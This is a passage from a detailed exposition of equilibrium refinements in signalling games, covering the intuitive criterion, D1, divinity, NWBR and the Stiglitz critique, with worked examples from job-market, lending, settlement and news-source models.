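Types 1 and 2 both get 1.36. Type 3 earns a wage of 3 and gets 3 − 3.27/3 = 1.91. Its education level of 3.27 is just high enough to keep type 2 from copying it, since type 2 would also get 3 − 3.27/2 = 1.36 at that level.

The highest wage the employer could justify under any belief is now 3. An education of m is dominated for type 1 if 3 − m is below 1.36, that is, if m is above 1.64. It is dominated for type 2 only if 3 − m/2 is below 1.36, that is, if m is above 3.27, and the limit is the same for type 3. If m is between 1.64 and 3.27, the employer has to rule out type 1 but may still be certain that the worker is type 2 and pay 2.

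| Unused education level | Types that remain | Lowest wage the employer may pay | Type 1 would get (now 1.36) | Type 2 would get (now 1.36) | Type 3 would get (now 1.91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1.7 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| 3.0 | 2 and 3 | 2 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

No type gains by deviating to any of these levels or to the ones between them, and beyond 3.27 no type could gain under any belief. The equilibrium therefore passes the intuitive criterion, even though types 1 and 2 send the same message.

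Wolitzky explains why the two-type argument fails with three types. If type 3 did not exist and types 1 and 2 pooled at the same wage of 1.36, type 2 could separate by choosing an education of 1. The highest possible wage would be 2, which would leave type 1 with only 1 after the cost of education and type 2 with 1.5. Once type 3 exists, type 1 can hope for a wage of 3 at an education of 1, which would leave it with 2, so the employer may believe that a worker who chooses this education is type 1. The employer can no longer believe this when education is above 1.64, but type 2 can count only on a wage of 2 there, which leaves it with at most 1.18, less than the pooling wage of 1.36.

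Many other equilibria pass for the same reason. In one, types 1 and 2 both choose an education of 0.3, so the employer cannot tell them apart, and type 3 chooses 3.57. In another, all three types separate, choosing 0, 1.4 and 3.4, although an education of 1 would be enough to keep type 1 from copying type 2.

The criterion still restricts what the highest type can do. Suppose type 3 and a lower type both choose an education of k and earn a wage w below 3. At an education slightly above k + 2(3 − w), types 1 and 2 would be worse off than at k, even with a wage of 3. Type 3 would gain from that wage, because each unit of education costs it only a third of a unit of income, so the equilibrium fails the criterion. For example, if all three types pool at zero, they get 2.1 each. With an education of 2 and a wage of 3, type 1 would get 1, type 2 would get 2, and type 3 would get 2.33.

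Kreps and Sobel show that, under some further conditions, the criterion selects full separation with any finite number of types if the sender can propose a price along with the message and the receiver can only accept or refuse. In the job market, type 2 could then offer an education of 1 for a wage of 1.99. Type 1 would get at most 0.99 from this offer, because the employer could not respond with a wage of 3. Type 3 would also do worse than in equilibrium, so the employer must believe that the worker is type 2 and accepts. Type 2 then gets 1.49 instead of 1.36, so the equilibrium in which types 1 and 2 share a message fails.

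### A different worst response for each type

The second step of the test compares each type's equilibrium payoff with the payoff it would get from the receiver's worst response for that type. Wolitzky points out that the worst response can differ between types, whereas the receiver can give only one response, possibly a random one, to a given message. This makes no difference in the job-market model, where a low wage is bad for every type. But when types rank responses differently, an equilibrium can pass the test even though no belief that the first step allows would support it.

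The earlier example with responses X and Y can be extended to show this. Three types all get 0 in equilibrium, and an unsent message would lead to these payoffs:

| Response | Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets | Type 3 gets | Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 from type 1, otherwise 0 |
| Y | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 from type 2, otherwise 0 |
| W | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 from type 3, otherwise 0 |

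A receiver who is certain that the sender is type 3 plays W, which deters every type, so the outcome is an equilibrium. The message is dominated for type 3, which gets −1 whatever the receiver does. Once type 3 is ruled out, the receiver plays X, Y or a mixture of the two. Type 1 would not gain if the receiver played X, and type 2 would not gain if the receiver played Y. Neither type is therefore sure to gain, and the equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion. But X would attract type 2, Y would attract type 1 and, as in the earlier example, no mixture of the two deters both.

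Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990) explain this leniency in *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games*. They let each type choose between its guaranteed equilibrium payoff and a message not sent in equilibrium, then repeatedly delete choices that no reasonable expectation could justify. An outcome passes an iterated version of the intuitive criterion exactly when keeping the equilibrium payoff survives this procedure with the types treated as separate players, each with its own conjecture about the receiver. If all types must share one conjecture, more outcomes fail.

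The iterated version repeats the first step after each round of deletions, because ruling out some types may also rule out the responses that other types were hoping for. Repeating the step doesn't help in the three-type job market, because wherever type 2 remains, type 3 does too, so type 2 can still hope for a wage of 3.

Another way to remove the leniency is to apply the test to the belief itself. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, requires the receiver's equilibrium belief to give no probability to deleted types if any type remains. The equilibrium in the example with X, Y and W fails this version, because only a belief that gives weight to type 3 could support it. In games that meet the premises of the theorem, the two versions select the same outcomes, because a receiver who is certain of facing the lowest remaining type gives every type its worst response at once.

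### When the lowest type is the most eager to deviate

In the job market, the intuitive criterion favours the high type once workers separate, because it lets them separate at the lowest cost. Li studies contracts in which it hurts every sender with something good to reveal. The sender offers a contract and may later break it, and only the sender knows how much breaking it would cost. In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate r, and an investor then chooses an amount i to lend. Lending costs the investor i + i²/2, and the loan is worth 2i to the borrower. The borrower owes i + ri but can default, in which case a court transfers the borrower's endowment θ to the investor.

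| | Borrower gets | Investor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower repays | i − ri | ri − i²/2 |
| Borrower defaults | 2i − θ | θ − i − i²/2 |

A borrower repays if the amount owed is no more than the endowment. Suppose the low type has an endowment of 0.1, as in Li's example, and the high type has 0.75. An investor who expects repayment lends i = r, which gives the borrower r − r². If the endowment were public, the high type would offer a rate of 0.5, borrow 0.5, owe exactly 0.75 and get 0.25. The low type could not credibly promise to repay more than 0.1, so it would offer a rate of about 0.092 and get 0.083.

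These offers are not an equilibrium when the endowment is private. The low type would copy the high type's offer, borrow 0.5, default and get 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But the types can pool on an offer that only the high type honours. Suppose 80 per cent of borrowers are high types and everyone offers 0.5. The investor expects one borrower in five to default and lends only 0.2. Each borrower owes 0.3. The high type repays and gets 0.1, while the low type defaults and gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The lowest-type belief deters other offers because a borrower the investor believes is the low type can get at most 0.083.

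This equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion. If a borrower offers 0.19, the investor will lend at most 0.19 under any belief. The low type would default on that loan and get 0.38 − 0.1 = 0.28, less than its equilibrium payoff of 0.3. The high type would repay and get 0.19 × 0.81 ≈ 0.154, more than its equilibrium payoff of 0.1. The criterion therefore requires the investor to believe that the offer comes from the high type. The investor then lends 0.19, so the high type deviates. A borrower who plans to default doesn't care about the interest rate and loses from any reduction in the loan, while one who plans to repay will accept a slightly smaller loan at a much lower rate.

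In the outcome that passes, both types offer 0.092, repay the loan and get 0.083. The low type is not making a large gain from default in this outcome, so an offer of 0.19 would no longer set the high type apart. If the investor responded to it by lending 0.19, the low type would get 0.28 instead of 0.083. No other unexpected offer would set the high type apart either. For a given loan and interest rate, the two types get the same payoff from repaying, and the low type gets more from defaulting because it has less to lose. Any response that would tempt the high type would tempt the low type at least as much, so the first step never deletes the low type while keeping the high one. The investor can therefore still believe that the low type made every unexpected offer, and neither type gains by deviating.

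Li proves that this holds for a general class of contracts. In every equilibrium that passes the criterion, each type gets exactly what the lowest type would get if its type were public, however rare the lowest type is. That is also the least any type can get in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the debt example, the high type gets a third of what it would get if investors knew its endowment. Both types and the investor would be better off in the equilibrium the criterion rejects, where the investor's expected payoff is 0.04 instead of about 0.004. Li shows that the equilibria that pass the criterion also survive several stricter refinements, which also give no reason to rule out the lowest type.

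The high type does better in the job market because education costs it less, so even when the low type gets only 1, there are education levels that only the high type would choose for a wage of 2. The high-type borrower has no offer that only it would choose.

Outside information about endowments helps borrowers only if it excludes the lowest type. Suppose some borrowers have an endowment of 0.3, and a rating agency certifies which borrowers have at least that much. A certified borrower with 0.75 then offers a rate of 0.24 and gets 0.18, the same as a borrower known to have exactly 0.3. Li predicts that when a rating sorts borrowers into bands, each borrower borrows on the terms that suit the weakest borrower in their band.

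## Divinity and D1: attributing a deviation to the type most willing to make it

In the three-type job market, the intuitive criterion lets types 1 and 2 share an education of zero, because either could gain from a little education if the employer paid enough for it. But education costs type 2 half as much as type 1, so a smaller raise would persuade type 2 to get some. Criterion D1, which Cho and Sobel take from Cho and Kreps, uses this difference by requiring the receiver to attribute an unexpected message to the type that would send it for the smallest reward.

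### The lowest tempting wage

Fix an equilibrium and an unsent message. Let G(t) be the set of responses that would make type t strictly better off than in equilibrium, and I(t) the set that would leave it exactly as well off. Both sets contain only responses, possibly random ones, that are optimal for the receiver under some belief. D1 deletes type t if there is another type t′ such that

G(t) ∪ I(t) ⊆ G(t′).

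In words, t′ would strictly gain under every response that leaves t no worse off than in equilibrium. The receiver must then assign t probability zero. If no type would gain under any response, the receiver may hold any belief. An equilibrium passes D1 if, for each unsent message, a single response deters every type and is optimal under some belief about the remaining types.

Both sets are empty for an equilibrium-dominated type, so D1 deletes it whenever another type could gain. D1 is therefore at least as strict as the intuitive criterion. It also removes the leniency that came from letting a different response deter each type.

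In the job market every type wants a higher wage and the employer never randomises, so the sets are easy to find. For each education level, a type's threshold is the wage that would leave it as well off as in equilibrium, which equals its equilibrium payoff plus its cost of that education. Any wage at or above one type's threshold makes every type with a lower threshold strictly better off than in equilibrium, so D1 keeps only the type with the lowest threshold.

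In the equilibrium where types 1 and 2 get no education and type 3 chooses 3.27, the payoffs are 1.36, 1.36 and 1.91. The threshold wages at an education of m are therefore

- type 1: 1.36 + m
- type 2: 1.36 + m/2
- type 3: 1.91 + m/3

| Unused education level | Type 1's threshold | Type 2's threshold | Type 3's threshold | Type 2's payoff at a wage of 2 (now 1.36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.94 | 1.95 |
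| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 1.75 |
| 1.0 | 2.36 | 1.86 | 2.24 | 1.50 |
| 2.0 | 3.36 | 2.36 | 2.58 | 1.00 |

Type 2 has the lowest threshold at every education level between 0 and 3.27, so D1 requires the employer to believe that a worker who chooses one of these levels is type 2, and to pay 2. Type 2 then gains by deviating to any of these levels below 1.27, and the equilibrium fails. The separating equilibrium with education levels of 0, 1.4 and 3.4, which also passed the intuitive criterion, fails too. Type 2 gets 1.3 in it but would get 1.5 by choosing an education level of 1, because D1 would make the employer pay 2 at that level.

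### What remains of the lowest-type belief

In the least-cost separating outcome, the three types choose 0, 1 and 3 and get payoffs of 1, 1.5 and 2. The threshold wages are now 1 + m, 1.5 + m/2 and 2 + m/3. Type 1 has the lowest threshold for education levels below 1, so the employer pays 1 there, and type 2 has the lowest between 1 and 3, so the employer pays 2. Neither wage reaches any type's threshold.

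For signals above 3, type 3 would deviate for a lower wage than any other type, but even that wage exceeds 3, the highest the employer could justify. Since no justifiable wage would tempt any type to deviate, D1 doesn't restrict beliefs at those signals, and the outcome passes the test.

D1 thus requires the lowest-type belief for education levels below 1, where the intuitive criterion only allowed it. Above 3, D1 permits this belief along with every other. Between 1 and 3, it forbids the belief, but the employer is still pessimistic relative to the next type up. She takes a worker with an education of 2.9 for an overeducated type 2 rather than a type 3 who fell slightly short. Cho and Sobel find the same pattern in general when messages lie on a single scale. The receiver can attribute a message between the equilibrium messages of two neighbouring types to the lower type.

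### Divinity

Banks and Sobel (1987) introduced a milder restriction, called divinity, in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*. Under divinity, the receiver may still assign positive probability to the less willing type but may not treat the deviation as evidence for that type.

An example from *Signaling Games* (Banks 1986, first chapter joint with Sobel) shows the difference. A defendant knows whether they were negligent and offers the plaintiff a settlement of 3 or 5. If the plaintiff refuses, the case goes to court, which costs the defendant 6, plus 5 paid to the plaintiff if the defendant was negligent. In one equilibrium every defendant offers 5, because the plaintiff would refuse 3. Refusing makes sense if the plaintiff thinks a defendant who offers 3 is negligent with probability at least 3/5.

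The intuitive criterion allows this belief, since both types of defendant would gain if the plaintiff accepted 3. But a defendant who was not negligent prefers offering 3 if the probability of acceptance is above 1/3, while a negligent one, who has more to lose in court, prefers it only if that probability is above 3/4. D1 therefore rules out the negligent type. The plaintiff then expects to win nothing at trial and accepts 3, so the equilibrium fails.

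Under divinity, the low offer must not make the plaintiff think negligence more likely than before. If the two types are equally likely, the plaintiff can put a probability of at most 1/2 on negligence and has to accept. If at least 60 per cent of defendants are negligent, the plaintiff can keep the prior belief and refuse, so the equilibrium is divine.

Banks and Sobel derive the permitted beliefs by supposing that all types expect the same response to an unsent message. Types that would gain send it, types that would lose do not, and indifferent types may send it with any frequency. Bayes' rule then gives a belief for each expected response, and the receiver may hold any of these beliefs or an average of them. They then discard responses that none of these beliefs would justify. This may rule out some of the beliefs, so they repeat the procedure.

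In the three-type equilibrium, if workers expected a wage of 2 at an education of 0.5, types 1 and 2 would deviate and type 3 would not. Under divinity, the employer could then believe that types 1 and 2 are present in their original proportions, and pay 1.36. Nobody would deviate for that wage. At an education of 1, type 1 needs a higher wage to deviate than either of the others, so it never deviates unless they both do. Every permitted belief therefore leads to a wage of at least 2, and type 2 deviates. The equilibrium fails divinity as well as D1, but at fewer education levels.

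### Two stricter tests

Universal divinity, also due to Banks and Sobel, removes the dependence on the prior by requiring a belief that would be permissible under every prior. In the settlement game, the only such belief is certainty that the defendant was not negligent. Cho and Sobel state universal divinity as a deletion rule, which makes it easier to compare with D1 and with Kohlberg and Mertens's "never a weak best response" (NWBR) test.

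| Test | When it deletes a type |
|---|---|
| D1 | One other type gains under every response that makes this type at least indifferent |
| Universal divinity | Under every such response some other type gains, but it may be a different one each time |
| NWBR | Some other type gains under every response that makes this type exactly indifferent |

Each test in the table deletes every type that the test above it deletes. Wolitzky teaches a hiring game that shows what allowing for different types adds. A firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker, and gets 0 if it does not. The worker doesn't know the firm's quality but wants to match their effort to it.

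| Worker's effort | High-quality firm gets | Medium-quality firm gets | Low-quality firm gets | Worker gets from a high-, medium- or low-quality firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2, 0 or −1 |
| Medium | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0, 1 or 0 |
| Low | −2 | −4 | −1 | −1, 0 or 1 |

In one equilibrium, no firm hires. A worker who received an offer would conclude that the firm had low quality and make little effort, so hiring would make any firm worse off.

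The low-quality firm breaks even by hiring, and so is willing to hire, if the worker is equally likely to choose medium or low effort. In that case the medium-quality firm gains 1 and the high-quality firm loses 0.5. The low-quality firm also breaks even if the worker chooses high effort with probability 1/5 and low effort otherwise, but then the high-quality firm gains 1.6 and the medium-quality firm loses 1.6. Both mixtures count because they are best responses for a worker who gives the three qualities probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, and who is therefore indifferent between all levels of effort.

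D1 does not delete the low-quality firm because neither of the better firms gains in both cases, so the lowest-type belief survives. But whenever the low-quality firm is willing to hire, at least one of the better firms strictly gains. NWBR therefore deletes the low-quality firm, as does universal divinity as Cho and Sobel define it. A worker who has ruled out low quality never chooses low effort, so every firm hires and the equilibrium fails.

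NWBR goes further still, and not always for good reasons. In another example from Banks's thesis, both types of sender get 0 in equilibrium, and an unsent message would lead to these payoffs:

| Response | Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets | Receiver gets from type 1 | Receiver gets from type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | −1 | −2 | 3 |

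The receiver would respond with C, which deters both types. Of the responses that some belief justifies, only playing B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3 leaves type 2 indifferent. Type 1 would gain from that mixture, so NWBR deletes type 2. A receiver who is certain of type 1 plays A. Type 1 wouldn't deviate to get that response, but type 2 would, so the equilibrium fails even though the receiver has ruled out type 2.

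Universal divinity keeps type 2, because A would make type 2 gain and type 1 lose. Cho and Sobel find this feature of NWBR "particularly unattractive" and point out that it can't arise under D1 or universal divinity. An outcome passes those tests if it would still be an equilibrium when only the surviving types could send the message.

### When D1 selects a single outcome

Cho and Sobel prove that exactly one outcome passes D1 in each of a broad class of games. These games have finitely many types, a message can be any number from 0 to a ceiling c, and responses also fill an interval. Payoffs are continuous, all types prefer higher responses, and the receiver responds more favourably to higher types, as in the theorem about lowest-type beliefs. The result also depends on two further assumptions.

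The more important condition is single crossing, a general form of the cost difference that Spence called critical. Take a low message and the response to it, and a higher message and the response to it. If some type likes the second pair at least as much as the first, every higher type must strictly prefer the second. In the job market, a raise of 0.5 compensates type 1 for up to 0.5 of extra education, type 2 for up to 1, and type 3 for up to 1.5. The name comes from a diagram of messages and responses in which two types' indifference curves cross only once.

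The other assumption is that each type's payoff has a single peak in the message when the receiver knows the sender's type. Without it, a type might have two equally good ways to separate.

Under D1, single crossing makes every shared message below the ceiling unstable. Suppose several types share a message k, and consider a slightly higher message. By single crossing, any response that would draw a lower type in the pool away from k would make the highest type in the pool strictly gain from switching. D1 therefore excludes all the lower types as possible senders of the higher message, and the receiver has to respond at least as favourably as to the highest type in the pool. The response to k reflects an average over the whole pool, so the highest type deviates to get a discretely better response at an extra message cost that can be arbitrarily small.

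If all three types in the job market pool at zero education, for instance, they earn 2.1 each. The intuitive criterion needs a large deviation to break this pool, because type 2 would also gain from deviating to any education below 1.8 if paid 3. Under D1, an education of 0.01 is enough, because type 3 has the lowest threshold wage there, so the employer must attribute the deviation to type 3 and pay 3.

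At the ceiling there is no higher message, so the argument stops. Return to two types in equal numbers and suppose that nobody can get more education than c:

- If c is 0.4, everyone chooses 0.4 and earns 1.5. The low type gets 1.1, more than the 1 it would get by revealing itself. D1 attributes any lower level to the low type, so nobody dares to get less.
- If c is 0.75, high types choose 0.75 and a third of the low types join them. The intuitive criterion rejected this partly separating equilibrium earlier, but only because of education levels that no longer exist.
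- If c is 1 or more, the least-cost separating outcome is feasible and D1 selects it.

In the first case all of the education is wasted, because everyone would still earn 1.5 if nobody got any. Such ceilings occur in applications. Cho and Sobel mention a model by Hoshi in which a government signals with low inflation but can't go below a certain rate, and one by Ramey in which a firm signals with low prices but can't go below zero. Types won't pool at the ceiling if the second-highest type would rather send some message and be taken for the lowest type than send c and be taken for the highest.

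D1 may also fail to select a unique equilibrium when there are few messages or responses. With only two messages, Cho and Sobel find a game in which a pooling, a partly separating and a separating equilibrium all pass D1, because the high type may prefer pooling to sending the higher message, even if that message would separate it. With only two responses, a continuum of pooling equilibria can pass, because the receiver may already give the pooled types the better response. If single crossing fails, D1 need not favour separation. In a variant of Milgrom and Roberts's model of limit pricing, where a monopolist's output signals its costs to a potential rival, the only equilibrium that passes D1 can be a pooling one that every type of monopolist prefers to any separating equilibrium.

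### The link with strategic stability

A strategically stable outcome has to survive every pattern of rare trembles. In generic finite signalling games, meaning those without unusual coincidences among the payoffs, a stable outcome always exists, and every stable outcome passes D1, universal divinity and NWBR. But an equilibrium can pass all three tests and still be unstable, as an example in Banks's thesis shows.

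Cho and Sobel show that D1, universal divinity and NWBR select the same outcomes in monotonic games, where all types rank the receiver's optimal responses, including randomized ones, in the same order. If the game is also finite and generic, these are exactly the stable outcomes. The hiring game is not monotonic, even though every firm prefers more effort to less. The high-quality firm prefers a 20% chance of high effort to a 50% chance of medium effort, with low effort otherwise in both cases, but the medium-quality firm has the opposite preference.

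The job market example shows why the two ideas coincide. Suppose there are finitely many education levels and wages, the two types are equally common, and the market is in the least-cost separating outcome. If only high types chose an education of 0.5 by mistake, the employer would pay 2 for that level. Low types would then start to choose it deliberately, and the wage would fall. At a wage of 1.5, the low type gets 1 at either level and has no reason to switch, while the high type would get only 1.25 there instead of 1.5. Since the mistakes are rare, few low types need to switch to bring the wage down this far, and the outcome hardly changes. Low types can restore equilibrium because they are willing to switch at a lower wage than high types, which is also why D1 attributes the deviation to them.

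If everyone pools at zero and only high types choose 0.6 by mistake, the employer pays 2 for that level. Other high types then follow, because they get 1.7 instead of 1.5. Low types would get only 1.4, so they stay at zero. The wage for 0.6 therefore stays at 2, and the pool breaks up.

Cho and Sobel's proof generalises the first case. It starts with whatever belief the trembles produce and shifts it towards the types that survive D1 until no type would gain from deviating, given the response. In a monotonic game, all the surviving types are then indifferent, so they are willing to send the extra messages that the shift requires.

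Kohlberg and Mertens's existence theorem covers only finite games. Manelli (1997), in *The Never-a-Weak-Best-Response Test in Infinite Signaling Games*, shows that equilibria passing the never-a-weak-best-response test also exist in a class of infinite signalling games. Any equilibrium that passes this test also satisfies universal divinity and the intuitive criterion, so equilibria satisfying those criteria exist in that class too.

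### When the stricter test favours pessimism

In the hiring game, NWBR rules out the lowest type as the deviator, along with the pessimistic beliefs that depend on it. In the model in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026), the same test rules out every type in a pool except the lowest. A news source sees the state of the world, a number θ, and reports a number r to a reader. The reader wants to take an action only if θ is positive. The source also wants the reader to take it in some negative states, and loses more utility the further its report is from the truth.

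Suppose the source gains θ + 1 from the action and a report costs it (r − θ)². In one equilibrium of this kind, the source reports 0.44 in every state between −0.36 and 0.44 and tells the truth otherwise. If all states in the range are equally likely, the average is slightly positive, so the reader acts on a report of 0.44. What should the reader believe after an unexpected report of 0.2? The source would switch to it only if the reader were likely enough to act:

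| True state | Probability of action that would make the source indifferent |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.98 |
| −0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 |

The source is most willing to deviate when the state is −0.36, the bottom of the pool. It tells its biggest lie there, so it benefits most from telling a smaller one, and it gains less from the action than in any other pooled state. NWBR therefore deletes every other state. The reader concludes that the state is negative and doesn't act, so the source doesn't benefit from deviating.

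Sanesi and Vaccari prove that the whole family of such equilibria, from those with substantial pooling to those with almost complete honesty, survives NWBR under a condition on costs that this example meets. The highest types in the pool don't break it up as they would in the job market, because the reader already gives the pooled report the best response they could get, so they gain nothing by revealing themselves.

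Where D1 leaves beliefs open, researchers sometimes assume the lowest type. Muñoz-Sobrado (2025), in *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity*, models a ruling elite that knows whether public spending has a high or a low value. The elite either provides public goods or keeps the revenue, and citizens then decide how much income to declare. If citizens expect the elite to keep the revenue, D1 requires them to attribute unexpected provision to an elite that knows the value is high, since that elite gains more from providing. If they expect provision, D1 does not restrict their beliefs about an elite that unexpectedly keeps the revenue, because its payoff from doing so is the same whatever they believe. Muñoz-Sobrado assumes that they then infer a low value, and presents this as a convention that makes the condition for the equilibrium as demanding as possible.

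### Why should willingness determine probability?

Because the sets in D1 are nested, the receiver doesn't have to know what response the sender expected. If all types expect the same response, whatever it is, the more willing type deviates whenever the less willing one does. The deviation therefore can't make the less willing type more likely relative to the more willing one.

This reasoning supports divinity, but D1 requires much more. Under D1, the more willing type becomes certain rather than just at least as likely as before, even if that type is very rare. If one worker in a thousand were type 2, D1 would still attribute the unexpected education to a type 2 worker.

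Being certain of the deviator's type can also make the belief wrong. Under D1, the employer in the three-type equilibrium attributes an education of 0.5 to type 2 and pays 2. At that wage type 1 would also deviate, since it would get 1.5 instead of 1.36, so the employer would be wrong to rule it out. Type 2 would deviate alone only if workers expected a wage between 1.61 and 1.86, rather than the 2 they would get.

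An education of 1 doesn't have this problem. At a wage of 2, type 2 would get 1.5, which is more than in equilibrium, while types 1 and 3 would get 1 and 1.67, which is less. Only type 2 gains, so the employer is right to believe that type 2 deviated. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, build a test on deviations like this one, where every type in some set gains and no other type does, whatever the receiver believes about which type in the set deviated. They prove that in monotonic signalling games only the least-cost separating outcome is immune to such deviations. This result supports the outcome D1 selects more than it supports the beliefs D1 imposes.

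Even divinity depends on the assumption that all types expect the same response. Battigalli and Catonini (2022) make this explicit in *The Epistemic Spirit of Divinity*. In their model, players share a belief about what happens in equilibrium, and the receiver thinks that the sender's expectations do not depend on the sender's type. One defence is that the sender formed those expectations before learning their type, but this doesn't fit a worker who has always known their own ability. The other is that the receiver has no reason to think that expectations differ in any particular direction.

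Battigalli and Catonini work out what these assumptions imply and get a weaker test than divinity, for two reasons. First, they don't require a deviating sender to be sure what the receiver will believe. It is unclear where such certainty would come from, since a sender who deviates on purpose evidently doesn't expect the response that the equilibrium prescribes. Second, divinity is applied to each unsent message separately, although a type willing to send one may prefer another.

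In their example, half the workers are good and half are bad. Each worker can stop after a bachelor's degree or go on to a master's or a doctorate. The employer can offer position 1, 2 or 3, each paying more than the last. In equilibrium everyone stops after the bachelor's degree, gets position 1 and has a payoff of 0. The employer would offer position 1 after a master's and position 2 after a doctorate.

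| Degree and position | Good worker gets | Bad worker gets | Employer gets from a good worker | Employer gets from a bad worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's, position 1 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Master's, position 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Master's, position 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Doctorate, position 1 | −5 | −8 | 3 | 3 |
| Doctorate, position 2 | −1 | −4 | 5 | 2 |
| Doctorate, position 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

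Whatever the employer believes about a worker with a master's, position 3 is never the best offer. A good worker would get a master's for at least an even chance of position 2 instead of position 1, while a bad worker would need a chance of at least 3/4. Under divinity, the employer must therefore think that someone with a master's is at least as likely to be good as bad, and so offers position 2. Workers then deviate by getting a master's, and the equilibrium fails.

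But suppose the employer thinks that workers who deviate expect the position that matches their degree, which is position 2 for a master's and position 3 for a doctorate. A good worker would then choose the doctorate, which gives a payoff of 4 instead of 2. A bad worker would get 1 from either degree and might choose the master's. Anyone with only a master's must therefore be a bad worker, so position 1 is the right offer. If bad workers choose between the two degrees at random, two thirds of those with doctorates are good, and position 2 is an optimal offer to them. Under these beliefs, a master's proves that a worker is bad, even though good workers are more willing than bad ones to get one.

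Cho and Sobel themselves have doubts about how much the selected outcome depends on the list of types. Without type 1, type 2 chooses no education and type 3 chooses an education level of 2 in the least-cost separating outcome, with payoffs of 2 and 2.33. If even one worker in a thousand is type 1, type 2 has to choose a level of 1 and type 3 a level of 3, and their payoffs fall to 1.5 and 2.

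## The Stiglitz critique and tests that compare whole equilibria

A rare type can change everyone's payoff in the two-type job market as well. Suppose one worker in ten is a low type, so p = 0.1. If nobody gets any education, every worker earns 1.9. The intuitive criterion rejects this equilibrium and selects the least-cost separating outcome, in which low types get 1 and high types get 1.5. Joseph Stiglitz objected to the reasoning behind this choice, and Cho and Kreps discussed his objection in the paper that introduced the criterion.

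### Following the inference through

The case against pooling starts from an unexpected education of, say, 0.15. A low type could get at most 1.85 there, less than its current 1.9, while a high type could get 1.925. The employer should therefore take a worker with 0.15 for a high type and pay 2. The criterion stops at this point. The critique, as Zeng sets it out, keeps going:

1. If the employer would pay 2 for an education of 0.15, every high type will want it.
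2. High types then no longer choose zero, so a worker without education must be a low type, and the employer pays that worker 1 instead of 1.9.
3. Low types now compare 1.85 with 1, so they choose 0.15 too.
4. An employer who foresees this expects both types at 0.15 and pays 1.9.
5. At that wage a high type gets 1.825, which is less than it had before, so it has no reason to deviate.

The comparison that excluded the low type is flawed. Uneducated workers earn 1.9 only because most of them are high types. Under the criterion, low types would stay at zero because of that wage, while high types would leave. But if high types choose 0.15, the employer would be wrong to believe that nine in ten uneducated workers are high types.

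Wolitzky gives a shorter version of the critique. If a deviating sender can make an implicit speech about what the deviation means, the game should include that speech and everything people would infer from it.

The argument doesn't apply to every pooling equilibrium. In step 3, low types follow the high types only to education levels below 1, because above that even a wage of 2 leaves them with less than 1. Suppose instead that p = 0.8, so the pooled wage is 1.2. A high type could then choose an education level of 1.1 and get 1.45. A low type would get only 0.9 there and would rather stay at zero for a wage of 1, so it is still correct to infer that the deviator is a high type. Pooling at zero fails the intuitive criterion at education levels between p and 2p, and some of these levels are above 1 whenever p is above 0.5. The critique therefore defends pooling at zero only when p is at most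 0.5, which is also when high types have nothing to gain from separating.

### What is at stake when low types are rare

Pooling at zero gives both types 2 − p. The least-cost separating outcome gives them 1 and 1.5 whatever p is.

| Share of low types, p | Both types, pooling at zero | Low type, separating | High type, separating | Average cost of education, separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
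| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.495 |
| 0 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 | 0 |

When p is below 0.5, both types prefer pooling. The average wage is the same either way, so workers' average loss from separation is what they spend on education. That loss grows as low types become rarer, because more workers pay for education to distinguish themselves from the low types.

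The high type's payoff jumps between the last two rows. It stays at 1.5 however small p becomes, then rises to 2 when p reaches zero. The education needed to deter imitation doesn't depend on how many low types there are, so high types get it even if only one worker in a million is a low type. If there are no low types, high types need no education. Zeng notes that the least-cost separating outcome generally has such a jump with any finite number of types.

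Kreps and Sobel consider this perhaps the least appealing feature of the result. If 1 per cent of used cars are lemons, the owners of all the good cars must offer long warranties to set themselves apart, but they could stop if there were no lemons. Kreps and Sobel find the harm that lemons do under pooling more reasonable, because it falls to zero as the share of lemons does.

The loss can be much larger than in the job market. *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) describes consultants worth 100 or 200 to a client, with only one in a hundred worth 100. Signalling costs the better consultants only slightly less than it costs the others. To deter imitation, the signal must cost a weaker consultant 100, so it costs a better one almost 100. Separation leaves the better consultants with little more than 100, when everyone could have had 199 if no one signalled.

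### The case for keeping the criterion

Even Cho and Kreps had reservations about the intuitive criterion. Its defenders need to argue only that pooling cannot be sustained, not that separation is a sensible way to run a labour market. They assume that while one worker considers an education of 0.15, the others are still at zero and the wage there is still 1.9. Sobel and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat the equilibrium payoff as guaranteed. If the first high type to deviate would gain, that worker has a reason to leave the pool, even if the gain would vanish once others followed.

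A critic can answer that the first high type gains only if the employer pays 2, and that the employer pays 2 only because high types in general would reason this way. An employer who believes that should also expect few high types among the uneducated. Kreps and Sobel report a similar objection, that once an equilibrium is in doubt, nobody can assume they will receive its payoffs.

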